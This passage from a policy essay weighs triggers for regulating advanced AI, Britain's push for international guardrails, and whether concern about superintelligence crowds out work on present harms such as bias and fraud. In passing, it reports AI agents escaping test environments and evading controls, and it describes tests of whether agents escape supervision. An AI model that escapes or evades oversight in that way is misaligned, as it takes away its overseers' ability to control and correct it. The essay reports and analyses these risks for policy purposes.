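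It is probably best to combine these indicators, so that crossing the threshold on any one leads to a closer look. This would cause more false alarms than a single threshold, but a closer look is cheap enough to allow that. Somebody has to keep paying for the measurements, though. Mengesha notes that when nobody maintains indicators, they become occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

### Evidence that comes too late

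Even an accurate trigger is useless if the measure takes too long to carry out. Suppose officials think that AI will become dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year. If new restrictions take a year to bring into force, officials must start when AI can complete 16-hour tasks. If the restrictions take three years, officials must start when AI can complete tasks of about ten minutes, which it could do long ago.

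Shortening the time a government needs to act may be more useful than arguing about how much evidence should trigger action. A government that has already created the legal powers, chosen the agency and practised the procedure could act in weeks, so it could wait for much better evidence. To limit misuse, a legislature might make each use of these powers expire after a few months unless it votes to continue.

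Growth also might not stay slow between measurements. If AI research sped up sharply inside a company, the indicator might pass from safe to dangerous before the next report was due, so annual reports would be a poor warning system for a fast-moving industry.

Some researchers expect that governments will accept expensive measures only after a serious incident. They may be right, but waiting for one is a bad plan. The incident might be too small to persuade anyone or too large to recover from, and officials would be designing their response during an emergency.

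### Why Britain is putting international rules first

Britain is waiting for agreement with other countries rather than for better evidence. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that he wanted a single set of global principles for the most advanced AI. President Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, Hits Radio reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. At home, the British government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

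Burnham's language became more urgent on 30 November, after Britain's AI Security Institute sent him a letter. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee, in an exchange published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute believed, though it "remain[ed] highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham made his announcement the day after the letter arrived, without waiting for greater certainty.

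The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants countries to agree on:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

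Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that the government would seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI bill, even though Parliament was pressing for stronger oversight at home.

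There is a reasonable case for Britain to seek international rules before domestic ones. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British law restricting training would not address most of the danger, and might persuade companies to do less work in Britain. Lifland and colleagues recommend the opposite order for the United States, where international rules could grow out of domestic ones. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less advanced models to copy or steal. That argument is much weaker for Britain because it depends on having the leading companies at home.

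The case for waiting is also weaker for rules that produce evidence. When Casper and colleagues compared governments in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of their 15 measures and Britain had adopted one, its AI institute. Two of Burnham's guardrails concern disclosure and independent checks. Britain could require both of companies that sell AI there, without waiting for the G20. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent. At the hearing, the MP Liam Byrne questioned whether they would cooperate, given how much evidence Anthropic had just redacted from METR's assessment.

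Britain is moving faster at home on cyberattacks, where it has more evidence. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government plans to pass a bill requiring providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

The guardrails are still principles without indicators or thresholds. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those standards could include some. Britain could also set a date on which it will introduce its own bill if the other countries have not agreed.

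## Does planning for superintelligence take resources from better-evidenced problems?

Much of the urgency behind Burnham's guardrails comes from the fear that people could lose control of AI. Many critics think that fear already distracts governments from harms AI is causing now, such as discrimination and fraud. They make four separate claims:

- Talk of extinction takes public attention. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".
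- It takes legislators' time. A House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.
- It takes money and skilled people. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that it diverts resources as well as legislators' attention.
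- It leads to policies that damage other aims. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting open models would leave powerful AI in few hands.

The *Nature* editorial also said that talk of doom suits technology companies. Yet Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, warned that year that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems. Meta released open models, so it had its own reason to want fewer restrictions.

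*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps that could each fail. For the argument to hold, talk of extinction must have the effect critics describe, and that effect must make the response to present harms worse.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants each took part in only one experiment: one had 3,000 Americans, one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one had 4,800 Americans.

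In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, or how much it would matter if it happened. In the third experiment, participants gave all three ratings.

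The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses at once. By convention, only a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

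| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

If warnings of extinction distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The negative result did not recur in the third experiment, where the margin of error ran from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distracting effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least immediately after people read the headlines.

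In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, since the existential harm is human extinction. Perhaps they didn't take extinction literally, or perhaps a ten-point scale was too narrow to show the difference.

These results don't settle the claims about budgets and laws. Participants could rate both dangers highly, but a government can't spend the same money on two programmes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar point that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms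 less visible. This could happen without any change in voters' opinions.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

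Most of the team work for campaigning organisations, and they take the danger of extinction seriously. They advise people who share that fear to talk about jobs and children instead. They measured which messages people found compelling, but not whether anyone then signed a petition. Their focus groups also suggested that people worried about their jobs rarely think of political action as the answer.

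If extinction is the least compelling theme, it probably isn't distracting voters from jobs and children. But a subject that doesn't interest most voters can still occupy a few hundred officials, as Coxon's warning did in Congress.

### Laws and legislators' time

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 enacted and proposed American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model sorted them by the risks they discuss.

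| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

The risk closest to most superintelligence arguments is AI pursuing its own goals. It appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination and about a fifth as many as privacy. Jobs and inequality get even less attention than this risk, but with 38 mentions, it is unlikely to have displaced them.

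Concentration of power looks more neglected than either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and 23.5% chose it as one of their three main concerns for 2025 to 2030, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Many critics of large technology companies and many people who fear superintelligence worry about concentration of power, so the two camps could ask together for more work on it.

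These counts are a rough measure of legislators' priorities. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order, and the counts don't include the time spent on either. They also can't show what legislators would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction.

State laws show a similar pattern. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws that American states had enacted that year by 1 July. Fourteen regulated companion chatbots, and at least six restricted how health insurers use AI. On the most advanced models, Illinois legislators had passed a safety bill, and Connecticut had protected whistleblowers. The most common kinds of new law in 2025 covered healthcare, chatbots and safeguards for innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025).

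Brennen describes the "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms, including in Colorado, where legislators greatly narrowed a law they had passed in 2024. But he suspects that federal pressure shaped the year's laws. President Trump had threatened to challenge state AI laws while exempting those on child safety, and much of the new activity went to child safety. Lawmakers' attention therefore seems to have shifted from discrimination to another present harm more than to superintelligence.

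The evidence from late 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it comprehensive. But at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and domestic bodies could deal better with the other harms. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if those bodies do address those harms.

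### Money and skilled people

Nobody seems to have compiled a reliable total of what governments and charities spend on superintelligence or on present harms from AI. The two categories overlap too much. For example, a team that tests whether a model can write malicious software is working on both.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to give its AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The £60 million a year is about 0.4% of the department's research budget for those four years, and only part of the institute's work concerns superintelligence.

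If ministers closed the institute, they might well spend the savings on promoting British AI rather than on tackling discrimination. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's £240 million came out of £2 billion for a plan that also included up to £500 million for a unit to build up British AI.

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £165 million for biosecurity, but only £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Critics could fairly ask whether £10 million a year is enough for a problem that worries so many voters, but they would still need to show that the jobs research would have received more if the institute's funding had not increased.

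The few figures available from charities don't suggest that campaigners on present harms lost money when talk of extinction became common in 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its previous grant in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grants to a few organisations are weak evidence about a whole field, and donors might have given more without the competition.

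There is even less evidence about whether planning for superintelligence draws skilled people away from other problems. *Big bang, low bar* cites a *Washington Post* article on how universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse", but a shift in students' interests does not measure how much work was lost elsewhere. Measuring that loss would require finding out what researchers who study how to control AI would otherwise have done. They might have investigated biased hiring software, or taken jobs making AI more capable.

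### Britain's institute drops bias from its remit

The British institute is the clearest case of a public body that stopped working on a present harm but kept working on loss of control. The UK government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

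On 14 February 2025, UK ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse.

The technology secretary told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which named bias. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a competition for ways to reduce it and through work on checking AI systems. The letter gave no budget for either, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the work moved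 or shrank. Kyle also wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves.

The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that a director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned" by the change. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the agency's new partnership with the defence ministry's scientists.

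These critics have a point, since the AI Security Institute's remit still covers loss of control but no longer covers bias. However, national security concerns probably displaced bias more than concerns about superintelligence did. The change mainly benefited work on national security and policing, including work on fraud and child abuse images, which are also present harms. Some work on how AI affects public opinion also continued, and the institute has since published a large study of how AI models persuade people.

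### Policies that damage other aims

A policy against superintelligence can do harm even if it draws no attention away from other problems. A ban on open models would take them away from small companies and researchers who study bias by examining a model directly. Expensive safety rules could also protect the largest developers from new competitors.

So far, American states have mostly avoided this. California's SB 53 doesn't forbid open models, and its heaviest duties fall on large companies. The Illinois bill adds compulsory outside audits from 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones. It may expect audits to hurt its rivals more, though it may simply prefer one standard to fifty state ones.

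The worldwide halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would be a much clearer case of conflict, because it would delay useful AI and might freeze the current ranking of companies. Legislators should count those effects against it even if it takes up none of their time.

Some critics also say that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development then caused the alarm. The paper accepts that talk of extinction could distract if it were very abstract and openly played down current harms.

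### What would the next million pounds achieve?

When an official is deciding whether to move a million pounds from work on superintelligence to work on discrimination by AI, the useful comparison is between what the next million would achieve in each area. Economists call the best alternative use of a resource its opportunity cost. Even if discrimination by AI matters enormously, the money might achieve more where it is.

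The table shows an invented example in which a British official divides £3 million between checking AI in hospitals and work on superintelligence. The hospital checks prevent deaths directly. The first £1 million spent on superintelligence lowers the risk of extinction by 0.2 in a million, which saves an average of 14 lives across Britain's 70 million people.

| Spending | Lives saved by hospital checks | Expected lives saved by work on superintelligence |
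|---|---|---|
| First £1 million | 40 | 14 |
| Second £1 million | 15 | 7 |
| Third £1 million | 4 | 3.5 |

Suppose an official has £3 million to divide between hospitals and planning for superintelligence. The first million spent on hospitals would save 40 lives, the second 15 and the third 4, because officials fix the easiest problems first. A million spent on superintelligence would save 14. The official should therefore spend £2 million on hospitals and £1 million on superintelligence, which would save 69 lives, compared with 59 if all the money went to hospitals.

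Now suppose a colleague thinks the work on superintelligence is ten times as effective as first assumed. The first million spent on it would then save 140 lives and the second 70, but the third would save only 35, so that million would be better spent on hospital checks. An official who thinks the work is only a tenth as effective as first assumed would spend all £3 million on hospital checks. Their hundredfold disagreement changes where £2 million goes, but both would spend at least £1 million on hospital checks.

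Real officials don't have these numbers, and many present harms, such as being unfairly refused a loan, can't be measured in lives lost. But officials can still ask what a programme would do with more money, and who would lose that money.

Planning for superintelligence competes with better-evidenced problems more for staff than for money. A government can borrow another million pounds more easily than it can find another person who knows how to test an advanced model. If the same five people have to check one model for racial bias and another for signs of sabotage, time they spend on one check is unavailable for the other. Legislators' time is also limited. Training more testers would help both causes, but it takes years.

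### Too many catastrophes to prevent

Sunstein describes how precaution could exhaust a budget. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards to which it can't assign probabilities. It faces just as many ordinary hazards, which would be bad or extremely bad and have known probabilities between 1% and 90%. The society could eliminate any of these hazards, but only at a high cost.

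Under the maximin rule, a society should eliminate the potential catastrophes it faces. Yet paying to eliminate even one might leave no money to address a hazard that is 90% likely. Sunstein thinks a society that followed the rule could end up in poverty without knowing whether any of the catastrophes would have happened.

The maximin rule may be even less helpful than that if applied strictly. If there are 20 equally terrible catastrophes and the society has the resources to eliminate only four, its worst possible outcome remains just as bad, so maximin gives it no reason to eliminate any.

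One reply is that the same defence often works against several catastrophes. Faster vaccine production would help against a natural virus, an escaped laboratory virus and a virus designed with AI, so they don't need separate budgets. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, since a procedure for shutting down data centres, for example, wouldn't help against asteroids.

A government could also spend no more than a fixed share of its safety budget, such as 5%, on hazards whose probability can't be estimated. The rest would remain for other dangers, however many catastrophes people imagined. But any cap is arbitrary, and 5% might be far too little if one of those catastrophes is coming.

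Within the cap, officials could rank hazards by plausibility and by the cost of reducing them. Loss of control over AI would rank fairly high on plausibility, because agents have already escaped from test environments. On cost, securing models against theft would rank above a worldwide halt because it is cheaper. Such a ranking needs rough judgements of probability, but Sunstein's example is a good reason to accept them.

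### Measures that serve both aims

Many robust measures also reduce present harms, so officials can often avoid choosing between the two causes.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against superintelligence | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Reveals chatbots that encourage self-harm | Reveals agents that evade controls | Which incidents companies must report |
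| Independent testing | Finds discrimination before a bank relies on a model | Finds dangerous abilities before release | Testers' time |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Exposes hidden defects | Exposes secret automated research | Very little |
| Restricting open models | Hinders some fraud, but also hinders outside researchers | Keeps dangerous models in fewer hands | Competition and open research |
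| Halting larger training runs | Does little about models already in use | Delays more capable systems | Useful AI that nobody builds |

Whether a shared measure serves both aims depends on how the law is worded. If the law requires companies to report only incidents that could lead to catastrophe, regulators may never hear about a hiring tool that rejects older applicants. But if companies must report every wrong answer, regulators may overlook a report of an escaped agent among thousands of others. Legislators could use one reporting system with separate categories and a shorter deadline for the most dangerous incidents.

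Tests for discrimination and loss of control overlap less than reports on them do. Testers check for discrimination by comparing how a model treats different groups of people, and for loss of control by watching what an agent does when it has a chance to escape supervision. But one law can give both kinds of tester the model access and legal protection they need.

Few governments have made even the shared measures compulsory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked at rules on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. Only the European Union had binding rules that covered AI generally in all four areas. Japan and Kenya addressed all four without binding law.

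### When visible harms crowd out rare ones

Some people have the opposite worry, that governments will spend all their effort on harms they can see. Parents can tell legislators about a child who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, but nobody can identify the people who are alive because a model was well secured.

The counts of state legislation fit this worry better than the claim that extinction risk dominates politics. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills introduced in 34 states in 2026, far more than on any other AI topic. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Americans rarely searched online for "AI regulation" until news of AI-related suicides spread in August 2025, even though prominent scientists had been warning of extinction for more than two years.

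But this evidence has the same gap as the evidence for distraction, because nobody knows how many laws on advanced models the states would have passed without the chatbot bills. Federal opposition may have stopped more of them than a shortage of time did. Children are being harmed now, so it is hard to fault legislators for starting with chatbots.

Work on visible harms can also help prepare for rare ones. By July 2026 California was considering a bill that would require companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots before releasing them. A regulator that learned to judge those assessments would be better prepared to judge one about loss of control. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will build support for stronger rules on AI in general. But once chatbots are safer for children, voters may be satisfied and stop asking for anything else.

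A government that caps its spending on speculative catastrophes could also set a minimum, so that work on rare dangers continues in years when nobody is asking about them. It would cost little to keep a few testers whose posts ministers can't reassign after the latest scandal.
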